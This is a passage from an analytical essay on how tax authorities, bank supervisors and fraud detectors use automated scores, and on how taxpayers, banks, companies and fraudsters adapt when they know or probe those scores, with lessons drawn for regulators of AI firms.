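The earlier version of the paper, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), estimated that Italian firms declared 6.3% to 7.7% more revenue on average than they would have if the audit thresholds had been secret. The lower figure assumes that, without knowing the thresholds, all firms would have expected the higher audit risk. The higher figure assumes they would have expected the lower risk. The estimate covers firms that paid personal income tax from 2007 to 2010. It comes from a model fitted to the bunching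 of declared revenue at the thresholds, because Italy never ran a secret version of the scheme.

The other estimate, a 16.2% rise in reported profits, appears in both versions and measures the effect of a reform. From 2011, the government gradually brought sectors into a "reward regime". Firms that met their threshold gained protection from additional kinds of audit, and the authority had one year less to audit them. The government also encouraged closer scrutiny of firms that fell short. Thresholds were already public before the reform, so it raised the benefit of meeting them without changing whether firms knew them.

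Many firms that had reported less than their presumed revenue raised their reports, while many that had reported more than this threshold reduced theirs relative to it. The increases outweighed the reductions. Over six years, firms in the reformed sectors reported gross profits 16.2% higher on average than firms in sectors still waiting to join. Their reported revenue was 2.4% higher in the first year and about 20.4% higher by the sixth.

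The 2024 version uses this reform to argue indirectly that publication raises more revenue than secrecy. In its model, each widening of the gap in audit risk at the threshold brings in less extra revenue than the one before. If widening an existing gap still raises revenue, the original gap must also have raised revenue compared with having no gap. The argument requires that audits are few and that the fall in audit risk above the threshold is large enough compared with the rise below it. It also requires a condition on how true incomes are distributed, which the paper considers mild but nobody can check directly.

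The reform is good evidence that firms respond to audit incentives, but weaker evidence about the effects of secrecy. To qualify for the reward, firms also had to keep several accounting ratios within accepted ranges, so the published threshold was only part of what changed. The sample includes only firms that filed every year for a decade, and these tended to be larger and more compliant than the rest. More importantly, in both versions, secrecy means that a firm expects the same audit risk whatever it reports near the threshold. A real secret screen directs audits at suspicious returns, and taxpayers have some idea of what looks suspicious. The finding that a published threshold works better than a flat risk therefore may not extend to a comparison with a good secret score.

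An AI regulator could not count on the same benefit. The state taxes reported revenue, so the Italian treasury gained even when a firm raised its figure only to avoid an audit. If an AI regulator published a threshold for complaints per thousand chatbot users, firms would have a reason to report fewer complaints, but users would benefit only if the chatbots improved.

### Evasion moves to what nobody checks

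A firm that has to report more revenue can often avoid paying more tax by reporting higher costs as well. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) documents this in Ecuador, where the tax authority notified firms when the revenue on their past returns did not match information from third parties. Firms that amended their returns raised their reported revenue, and they matched the authority's estimate when it had given them one. But for every extra $100 of revenue, they also reported $96 of extra costs, which were harder for the authority to verify, so their taxable profit rose by only $4.

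The Italian scheme limited this trick because presumed revenue depended partly on reported costs. If a restaurant claimed to have bought more food, its presumed revenue went up. Costs in the reformed sectors still rose by 20.7% in the final year, about as fast as revenue, but profits rose too. A regulator can borrow the idea by choosing two measures so that a firm that misreports to improve one makes the other look worse.

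Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors companies reporting more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunched just below that threshold, reporting less revenue to avoid the unit's attention. The bunching was stronger in sectors whose sales leave a longer paper trail, where a well-staffed unit can do more with the records. Di Gregorio and colleagues observe that the Italian design instead encourages firms to report more, because it reduces scrutiny for those that do.

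Rules that apply only to large AI developers resemble the Spanish threshold more than the Italian one. A developer near the revenue limit in the Illinois law would have a reason to stay under it or, if the law's definition allowed, to book some revenue elsewhere.

American tax data show the same pattern more broadly. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a Government Accountability Office review of IRS estimates of unpaid tax, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties such as employers report most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. Part of the gap may reflect differences between employees and the self-employed, who also make more honest mistakes. Even so, independent information seems to matter a great deal, and a score based only on the taxpayer's own return cannot replace it.

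### The secret American score

The IRS has used the Discriminant Index Function (DIF) since 1969 to score individual tax returns. A higher score means the return is more promising for an audit. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that DIF accounted for about 29% of the audits that the small-business division's field examiners closed in fiscal year 2023. The public report blacks out many details of how the IRS's selection models work.

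DIF depends on audits of returns chosen at random rather than on suspicion. For the National Research Program, IRS analysts group individual returns, for example by income and self-employment, and draw a random sample from each group for examiners to audit. Analysts can then use the results to look for the combination of entries that best separates returns with errors from accurate ones, and score all other returns with it.

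These random audits address the selective-labels problem. A tax authority knows whether a return is accurate only if it has audited it. If a screen chose the audited returns, the authority learns nothing about the ones the screen let through, and a new screen trained on the results will miss the same kinds of errors.

Suppose 10,000 taxpayers claim large deductions and 90,000 do not. The authority audits 1,000 people from the first group and finds that 300 of them cheated. A screen trained on these audits will keep choosing people with large deductions. If the authority instead audited 1,000 people at random, about 100 would come from the first group and 900 from the second. If 90 of those 900 had cheated, the authority could estimate that 9,000 people in the second group cheated, compared with 3,000 in the first.

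As the old screen predicts, an audit would still be more likely to find something in the first group. But the screen would not show that three-quarters of the cheats were in the second. If more cheats learned to avoid large deductions, only the random audits would show where the cheating had moved. Taxpayers also cannot learn to avoid a random draw, so the authority can publish exactly how it works.

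Random audits are unpopular because most of them fall on people the tax authority has no reason to suspect, and the examiners could be pursuing larger sums elsewhere. The IRS cut its random audit program heavily as its resources shrank.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Random within groups |
| 2018 | 4,000 | Random within groups |
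| 2019 | 8,000 | 5,500 random within groups, 2,500 by predicted tax change |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Random within groups |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 random within groups, 2,500 by predicted tax change |

Since 2019, the IRS has used AI models to design the sample. In the random part, the models help form the groups, to catch more returns with new kinds of error, and every return still has some chance of selection. The IRS picks the other 2,500 returns because the models predict large corrections, so those returns alone would reintroduce the selective-labels problem.

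A smaller sample can still give a fair picture of the whole country. If 10% of taxpayers made a certain error, a simple random sample of 1,500 would estimate that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for a sample of 14,200. The loss of precision is more serious for small groups. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. IRS officials hope to fill such gaps with results from ordinary audits, but the agency used screens to choose many of those cases, so they are not a random sample.

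### AI models that learn without audits

The newer IRS models that TIGTA reviewed train on current tax returns, so they don't need audit results, which are in short supply. They learn how the entries on a return usually relate to one another, calculate an expected value for each line, and compare it with what the taxpayer reported. A large difference raises the risk score. The IRS uses one such model to suggest which three issues an examiner should check on an individual return that DIF has already selected. It uses others to find unusual returns among mid-sized corporations and very large partnerships.

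With this approach, the IRS can retrain the models every year without waiting for audits that may take years to finish. But the models may flag honest returns that are unusual and miss dishonest ones that look ordinary. If most contractors hide a fifth of their cash income, the model will treat the lower figure as normal, much as the Italian thresholds could reflect past evasion. A taxpayer who knew how the model worked would try to keep every entry in proportion to the others, and an accountant with many similar clients would have a good idea of the usual proportions.

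TIGTA found little evidence about whether the models choose better audits. In a controlled pilot, the IRS compared human staff with the model that suggests issues. It then moved 14 people from sorting returns to examining them, which it expected to add about $26 million a year in tax assessments. The IRS tested the corporate model using past audit results but ran no randomised trial, and it had no specific data on the audits that followed. The 82 audits of returns that the partnership model had marked as high risk were still open.

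In a pilot, a fourth model for choosing individual returns to audit produced more assessed tax per hour of examination, but more of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed. The IRS had not decided whether to use it. Better software could not settle which result matters more, because that depends on whether the aim is to raise money or to avoid bothering honest taxpayers.

TIGTA concluded that the IRS had no adequate process for showing that its AI models outperform the older methods. A year earlier, GAO had found the same weakness in the AI models used for the random audits. The IRS had no plan for evaluating those models, although it had already stopped using the old sampling method. The documentation was also too incomplete for an analyst to run or update the models. The IRS agreed with both watchdogs' recommendations.

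Audit results can also mislead the people who use them to choose the next audits. The IRS audits many claims for tax credits by letter, and if the taxpayer does not reply, it usually changes the tax bill and closes the case. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) points out that the IRS counts such cases as successes. Because the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it may choose the kinds of people who don't answer letters. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others. Some of the risk scores in the system that selects these returns had not changed since 2001.

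An AI regulator could make the same mistake. If it treated a firm's failure to hand over logs as a confirmed breach, an AI auditor trained on its cases would learn to flag small firms with poor record-keeping. A large firm that always handed over misleading logs promptly would look safe.

### More software and fewer audits

The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. More than a quarter of all the entries in the IRS's list of AI projects lacked an explanation of how the project would benefit the agency. IRS officials said the agency had also contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but the list left them out.

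Over the same period, the IRS lost many of the employees who act on the software's findings. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 19,612 a year later, and to 17,517 by January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, which covers a later TIGTA report. The small-business division, which usually brings in the most enforcement revenue, paused new audits from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

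The reported fall in IRS audits depends on which audits are counted. Money (2026) cites the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog within the IRS, which counted 205,000 audits opened in fiscal year 2025, down 39% from 335,000 the year before. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* cites the same service for a fall of more than 120,000. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reports a 30% fall, but only for audits of individuals. Audits of partnerships fell more steeply, by 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026).

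IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that technology was helping the agency target its audits more efficiently. It isn't yet possible to tell from the money collected whether this is true. Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, but audits often take years, so much of that money would have come from cases that began before the cuts. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of the next fiscal year. However, most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, not from audits.

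It may also take years to learn whether taxpayers have started to evade more. The IRS published its estimate of unpaid tax for 2014 to 2016 only in October 2022. For its 2021 projection of $688 billion, it generally assumed that people complied at the same rates as in those earlier years, so the projection cannot show whether their behaviour changed.

The cuts could eventually weaken the software as well. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with less data for training new models or retraining old ones, such as after a change in the law. One official said the agency might not use a model for prioritising returns because it might have nobody to carry out the audits.

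### Evasion that auditors miss

Random audits solve the problem of which cases to examine, but examiners still have to recognise evasion. The IRS found that some examiners detect much more unreported income than others, so it adjusts the results of its random audits with a technique called detection controlled estimation. For example, if one examiner finds an average of $1,000 of unreported income on a certain kind of return, and the best examiner would find $2,000 on comparable returns, the IRS assumes that the first examiner missed half.

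For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the official estimate of tax lost each year through underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, so almost half of that total is evasion that no examiner found. For people who run their own unincorporated businesses, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

The true figure could be higher, because the adjustment misses any scheme that even the best examiners miss, or lower, because the technique can treat examiners' wrongful rejections of honest claims as superior skill. The smaller samples also make estimation harder, because the method generally needs each examiner to audit at least 15 returns with the same kind of entry. GAO also found that officials in the division whose examiners carry out the audits were unfamiliar with the technique, so nobody was using it to find out what the examiners were missing.

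In one pilot, the IRS gave returns from people with incomes above $30 million both to its usual examiners and to specialists in very wealthy taxpayers. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. If the usual examiners never find what the specialists look for, neither the random audits nor the adjustment will include it. Any screen trained on the usual examiners' findings has the same weakness, which is likely to be worst for the richest taxpayers because they can pay for the most sophisticated schemes.

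IRS officials said they could not test the adjustment in the field because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. A regulator of AI systems might not have this limitation. It could have two teams examine the same deployment independently, or plant known faults in a test copy and count how many each team finds.

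## What happens when banks and companies know how they will be read?

Bank supervisors, like tax authorities, work mostly from documents and figures prepared by the firms they oversee. They increasingly monitor those firms with supervisory technology, which is software that often uses machine learning. McCaul (2024), then a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, described several of the central bank's tools in *From data to decisions*. Athena searches and sorts supervisory documents, Heimdall processes the questionnaires that banks submit about the fitness of new directors, and Navi maps who owns whom. There is little public evidence on whether banks have changed what they write because of such tools, but there is much more on older kinds of automated reading, especially the stress test.

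### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's does. The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a recession where unemployment rises to at least 10% and the prices of houses, offices and shares fall. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and trades, and the Fed's models use these to project each bank's income and losses over a little more than two years.

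In its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. The ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

Since 2020, a bank's stress test result has directly affected how much capital it must hold. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula for this requirement, the stress capital buffer. The buffer is the largest projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a projected fall of 3 percentage points, and planned dividends worth half a point. Its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion on top of its other requirements. If it rearranges its assets so that the projected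 fall is 2.5 points, it needs $5 billion less capital, even if it is just as likely to fail in a real recession.

A tax authority's score only leads to an audit, in which an examiner might discover the truth. The stress test directly sets the requirement, so a bank that improves its result benefits immediately.

### A theory of when to keep the model secret

For years, the Fed published only a broad description of its stress-test models. Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". In 2019 the Fed began to disclose certain equations and show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still held back the full models.

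Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, worked out when each side is right. Their model has one bank and one regulator. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate of this from its stress-test model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset is good enough. The bank always passes if it picks the safe asset, but if it picks the risky one, it passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

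The regulator announces the pass mark and its disclosure policy before the bank chooses. In the model, a bank that can see the regulator's estimate games the test by taking the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even when it knows that the regulator is mistaken. A bank that can't see the estimate has to weigh its chance of passing, q. If it gains u from passing and loses c from failing, it takes the asset only if qu is at least (1 − q)c, which means that q must be at least c/(u + c).

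Suppose 300 banks each consider one risky investment. A third of the investments are strong and would each benefit society by $2 million, a third are fair and would each benefit it by $1 million, and a third are weak and would each cost it $4 million. Each bank knows which kind it has, but the regulator sees only its model's score.

| Investment | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
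| 100 strong | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 fair | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 100 weak | 5 | 10 | 85 |

Only high scores pass a hard test, but medium scores also pass an easy one. A bank that invests gains $1.5 million if it passes and loses $1 million if it fails, so it invests when it has at least a 40% chance of passing.

If the regulator publishes its model and sets the easy test, every bank can work out its own score and invests if it will pass. Society gets 90 strong investments, 70 fair ones and 15 weak ones, for a net benefit of $190 million. If the regulator keeps the model secret and sets the hard test, the weak banks stay out, but so do the fair ones, which have only a 30% chance of passing. Only 50 strong investments go ahead, and the benefit drops to $100 million. Banks complain about secrecy for this reason, but the regulator can keep the model secret and make the test easier. The strong and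 fair banks then invest, the weak ones stay out because they have only a 15% chance of passing, and the benefit rises to $250 million.

This no longer works if the banks are more willing to take risks. If passing brings them $7 million instead of $1.5 million, they will invest even with only a 12.5% chance, so the weak banks will gamble on the easy test. The hard test would keep them out but also block many useful investments.

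The regulator can do better by telling each bank only whether its score is high. All the banks with high scores invest, including five weak ones. A weak bank without a high score now knows that its chance of passing is only 10 in 95, or about 10.5%, so it doesn't invest. Strong and fair banks without high scores still find the gamble worthwhile.

| What a bank learns | Test | Net benefit, cautious banks ($ million) | Net benefit, bold banks ($ million) |
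|---|---|---|---|
| Its score | Hard | 110 | 110 |
| Its score | Easy | 190 | 190 |
| Nothing | Hard | 100 | 130 |
| Nothing | Easy | 250 | 190 |
| Whether its score is high | Easy | 230 | 230 |

With bold banks and the easy test, secrecy and publication do equally well only because the example has just two pass marks. If scores are spread evenly within the medium band, a secret pass mark partway through it would just deter the weak banks and bring in almost $220 million. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full publication when the regulator can set the pass mark freely. They also find that partial disclosure with a harder test can be better still when banks strongly want the risky asset.

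Partial disclosure works only if the regulator can commit to an honest rule, which a real regulator may not be able to do. If banks suspected it of calling every score low to frighten them, they would ignore the message. Without that commitment, the regulator may have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

The regulator may also have to use one pass mark for very different banks. Bold banks may gamble if the mark is easy enough for cautious ones, but making it strict enough to prevent this may discourage the cautious banks from useful lending. Leitner and Williams find that full publication is better than secrecy if the banks differ enough. This could matter a great deal for AI, since one rule on hiring software might cover both a multinational and a firm with twenty employees.

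A more accurate model makes secrecy more effective, because weak banks are less likely to pass, but it also reduces the harm from publishing the model, because the bank's private knowledge matters less. A regulator that buys a more accurate AI auditor would therefore still have to decide how much to reveal about it.

The theory leaves out some important practical issues. It assumes that the bank cannot falsify the data it gives the regulator. It also assumes that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the regulator's model, although letting them do so is one of the main arguments for publishing it.

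### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

American banks got the models published by going to court. In December 2024, their trade associations sued the Fed over the secrecy of the test, drawing on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires US agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, later called the new transparency "critical" for the Fed to meet its obligations under that law.

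The Fed announced in the same month that it would disclose all the models and invite comments on them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, supported the change but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Board voted for a detailed proposal in October 2025, with only Governor Michael Barr dissenting, and published it formally in November. Under the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed would publish full documentation of its models every year and take comments on any important changes to them. It would also take comments on each year's scenario before using it.

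One argument for publication is that a bank can decide more sensibly whether to enter a new line of business if it knows how much capital the business will require. The Fed expected this to help banks lend more. The other argument, made by Miran (2025) in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, is that the test had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure brings, and that comments would improve it over time. Outsiders can find errors that a regulator has missed, and a bad error in a secret model can misdirect capital for years.

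Barr expected banks to use what they learned to lower their requirements without becoming safer. He gave an example from the late 2010s in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech delivered two months before the proposal was formally published. Some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prices that soon became prohibitive.

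The hedges support Barr's claim that banks will game a test, but they are weaker evidence for keeping the models secret. Banks used them while the full models were still secret, because they could predict roughly what kind of recession the Fed would imagine. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges, as Guynn, the bank lawyer who defended publication, would have wanted. Full disclosure would also let a bank compare the Fed's estimate for each type of asset with its own and buy more of whatever the Fed's model made look too safe.

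If many banks did this, they would hold the same assets. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, feared a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's. Leitner and Williams suggest that even showing how the model treats hypothetical portfolios could make banks' holdings more alike. AI deployments could also become more alike if every vendor designed its product around the same gap in a published screen.

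Barr also objected to the comment process. Banks will complain about any part of a model that overstates their losses but have no reason to mention the parts that understate them. If the Fed corrects only the errors it hears about, capital requirements will fall year after year. Public interest groups can submit comments too, but they have less at stake in any one equation and less data to challenge it with.

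The process could also make models slow to change. Barr's precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator had left its model and parameters unchanged the whole time the test was in force and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices, neither of which required the companies to game the test.

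The Fed published its models and changed them at the same time, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase came from milder assumptions, not from anything banks did in response. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of the increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, partly because the new income model relied on estimates from the banks. He also complained that the Fed acknowledged gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

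The Fed released the model documentation with the proposal, before the public could comment on the disclosure. Barr pointed out that the Fed could not take the documentation back if commenters made a persuasive case against disclosure. A regulator that is unsure about publishing a model can keep it secret for another year and still publish it, but once it has published, it would have to build a new model to regain secrecy.

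In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. It still ran the 2026 test, but the results did not change how much capital banks had to hold. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the comment process was already making the test stagnate and that the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels".

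The final rules followed on 30 September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board approved them by six votes to one. A Chinese news account, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), describes them as largely the same as the proposals. The Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028, if a bank takes the test in consecutive years, the Fed will base its buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

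Gaming may become harder because banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. A bank that hedges against one shock will gain little if the other still hurts it, so it has to hedge against both or actually take less risk.

It is too early to know whether banks will game the test, as Barr predicted. The projected fall in banks' capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, but this is weak evidence of gaming. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the change mainly to higher projected income, in which rising long-term interest rates played a key part. Changes to the models may also have contributed, since Barr had said in February that they made the 2026 test less severe. Banks also had less reason than usual to game the 2026 test, because it had no effect on that year's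 buffers. Better evidence might come from tracking whether banks shift their holdings from assets that the published models treat harshly to assets that they treat lightly.

Barr would prefer that the Fed stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Ordinary regulation would instead set buffers high enough to make up the difference, and the Fed could then change its models and scenarios whenever it liked. Banks would have less to gain from a good result, and the legal case for publishing the models would disappear. Barr concedes that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely. He would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, which would bring back some of the incentive to game the test. An AI regulator that used its AI auditor only to decide where to send examiners would make a similar trade-off.

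### When banks model their own risk

In the stress test, the supervisor runs the model, but large banks have been able to use their own models for much of their other capital requirements, with the supervisor's approval. The Basel II rules, an international agreement that many countries adopted from 2007, let a bank estimate the probability that each borrower would default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. The reasoning was that banks know their borrowers better than any supervisor does. One of the arguments for having AI firms monitor themselves uses the same reasoning.

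Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what happened in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). They used the national credit register, which records large loans by every bank. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the old, simpler rules. A company could also have loans of both kinds from different banks, so the researchers could compare how banks treated the same borrower.

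Banks' models made the loans look safer than they were. In the 2016 working-paper version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. Loans under the banks' own models had lower capital requirements than other loans but higher default rates and losses. For example, if a model predicts that 1.5% of a group of loans will default and 2.25% do, the bank has missed a third of the defaults.

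The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk their models underestimated, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. The underestimates were also larger at banks that had more to gain from them. Some of the error could still have been accidental, because a financial crisis began soon after the models were introduced.

The interest rate was useful evidence because the bank had set it for a different purpose. A bank that charged too little for risky loans to deceive its supervisor would lose money on them. Firms that deploy AI also produce records for people other than the regulator. If a company tells the regulator that its chatbot rarely makes serious mistakes but buys expensive insurance against them, an examiner should ask why.

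*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found a similar problem in banks' trading, using a sample of 18 large institutions in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2012. Each reported its value at risk, a level that its trading loss should exceed on only one day in a hundred. In a quarter with 63 trading days, an honest, accurate bank's losses would exceed that level on about 0.63 days on average.

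When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the risk level it had reported more often in the following quarter. A drop of one standard deviation in the ratio of equity to assets was associated with about 1.3 more of these exceptions, an increase equal to roughly twice the average number. Banks short of capital have the most to gain from reporting low risk, since new capital is expensive for them. Underreporting was also more common when the whole financial system was under strain, so the reports were less reliable when supervisors most needed them.

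The rules penalized underreporting only weakly. Banks normally had to hold capital equal to three times their reported value at risk. If losses exceeded the reported value more than four times in a year, the multiplier rose, up to a maximum of four for ten or more such losses. A bank with a true value at risk of $100 million would need $300 million of capital if it reported honestly. If it reported $70 million, it would need only $280 million, even at the highest multiplier.

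In general, the highest multiplier, four, does not deter a bank that underreports by more than 25%, because four times three-quarters is three, the multiplier for a bank that reports accurately. Supervisors could also order the bank to fix its model or stop using it, so the full penalty was larger than this calculation implies. The penalty was still too small, but counting exceptions was a good check. It compared a forecast with what happened next, and the bank could not easily change the result afterwards.

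A similar check could work for AI if a firm had to predict something that others could later count, such as the share of its automated loan refusals that an ombudsman would overturn. The check would be much harder to apply to rare disasters, which might not happen for a decade even if the firm had greatly understated their probability.

### Companies that write for software

Firms adjust their wording as well as their numbers for automated readers. American public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investment funds have long used software to download thousands of these reports and extract information to trade on. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023) asked whether companies had begun to write with this software in mind.

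To measure how many of a company's readers were machines, the researchers used SEC logs of the internet addresses that downloaded each filing. They counted a download as automated if its address fetched filings from more than 50 companies in a day, since hardly anyone would read that many. Automated downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. A company could get a fair idea of its own machine readership from the downloads of its earlier filings.

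Companies that could expect more automated downloads produced filings with tables and numbers that software could extract more easily. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Making filings easier to process is harmless and probably helpful. The association might also arise because companies with modern reporting systems attract more automated readers, so it doesn't alone show that companies were trying to influence anybody.

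The evidence on wording is stronger because the method of scoring it changed on a known date. Programs often measured the tone of a text by counting negative words. Many used a general-purpose list from Harvard, which works badly for finance because it counts words such as "liability" and "tax" as negative. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for financial documents, and it soon became a standard tool. Companies now knew which words were likely to count against them, even though the new list didn't change how a human would read a filing.

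Before a new list of negative words was published in 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few used those words to a similar extent, relative to the words on the Harvard list. After publication, the companies with many machine readers cut back on the newly listed words more than the others did. If they had just had better news to report, their use of the Harvard words should have fallen in the same way, so they were probably responding to the new list.

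The practice continued after the software improved. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that interprets words in context, so swapping a few of them for synonyms does not improve the score. Companies with more machine readers then also reduced the negativity that BERT would measure. This was harder, but BERT was freely available, so a company could run a draft through it and revise until the score improved.

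Executives also seem to have changed how they speak. Some investors use software to analyse executives' voices on conference calls, and executives whose companies had more machine readers sounded more positive and excited.

The readers in this study were mostly investors' algorithms, not regulators. Quantitative hedge funds were among the heaviest downloaders, and a company that improved its tone might hope for a higher share price or cheaper funding. The effects were stronger at companies that needed outside funding, which fits this explanation. Companies have different reasons to worry about a regulator, which can demand more documents and punish false statements.

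The threat of punishment appears to discourage companies from managing their tone. Those at higher risk of being sued did it less, presumably because a cheerful filing can become evidence against them when bad news comes out. A regulator that treats misleading wording as a breach might therefore see less of this behaviour than investors do. But it is hard to prove that a filing is misleading when every statement in it is true and the company has only chosen milder words.

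## What happens when fraud detectors face opponents who adapt?

A company that chooses milder words for its filings still has to worry about lawsuits, but people who pay with stolen cards are already breaking the law and expect to lose each card within days. They can therefore try things that no bank or taxpayer would risk. Card companies and online shops have used fraud-detection software for decades. The software keeps losing accuracy as fraudsters adapt, but it is still worth running, for reasons that apply to only some AI harms.

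### The fraudster finds out first

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that a large European payment processor used every day. Simple rules refuse the most obvious frauds while the customer waits. A model trained on past payments then scores each authorised payment, partly by comparing it with the cardholder's habits. Investigators take the highest scores, phone the cardholders and block the card if they confirm a fraud. They can check very few payments, perhaps a hundred cards a day. For the rest, the company waits for complaints and assumes a payment was genuine after about a month without one. It retrains the model daily on these results.

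A fraudster doesn't have to wait to learn from a detector's decisions. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a real-time check takes about a tenth of a second, and also measures how long a real system took to block defrauded cards. The table lists these times alongside what a fraudster could plausibly have learned by then.

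| Time since the first fraud on a card | What the fraudster could know | What the card company knows |
|---|---|---|
| One second | Whether the payment went through | The model's score |
| One hour | Which amounts and shops work | Fraud on about 1% of defrauded cards |
| One day | Whether the method works on other cards | Fraud on about 30% of them |
| A week to ten days | Whether it still works after the model's latest update | Fraud on most of them |

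Suppose a gang finds a trick that gets forty payments of $100 a day past a company's fraud model. If the company learns of the frauds after ten days and retrains the model once a week, the gang may have 17 days and take $68,000. Retraining as soon as the company learns of the frauds would still leave the gang ten days and $40,000. To reduce the loss further, the company has to learn of the frauds sooner.

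The delay also makes the model look better than it is. If there are 100 frauds on Monday and the model catches 60, its sensitivity is 60%. But if cardholders have reported only 12 of the other 40 by Tuesday, the company measures a sensitivity of 83%, or 60 of 72 known frauds. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that payment companies commonly observe results for 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model, by which time fraudsters may have changed their methods. The company also never learns whether the payments its model blocked were genuine, which is the selective-labels problem that tax authorities face with unaudited returns.

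Fraudsters use their head start to experiment. At Amazon, they "poke" around for holes and then cluster just below the threshold for investigation, according to *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026). The same bunching appeared in Italian tax returns. Amazon's system responds by giving more weight to orders near the threshold when it updates. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old tricks to see whether the detector still catches them, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out. A model that forgets last year's fraud to make room for this year's may therefore have to learn it again.

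### Planning for the opponent's next move

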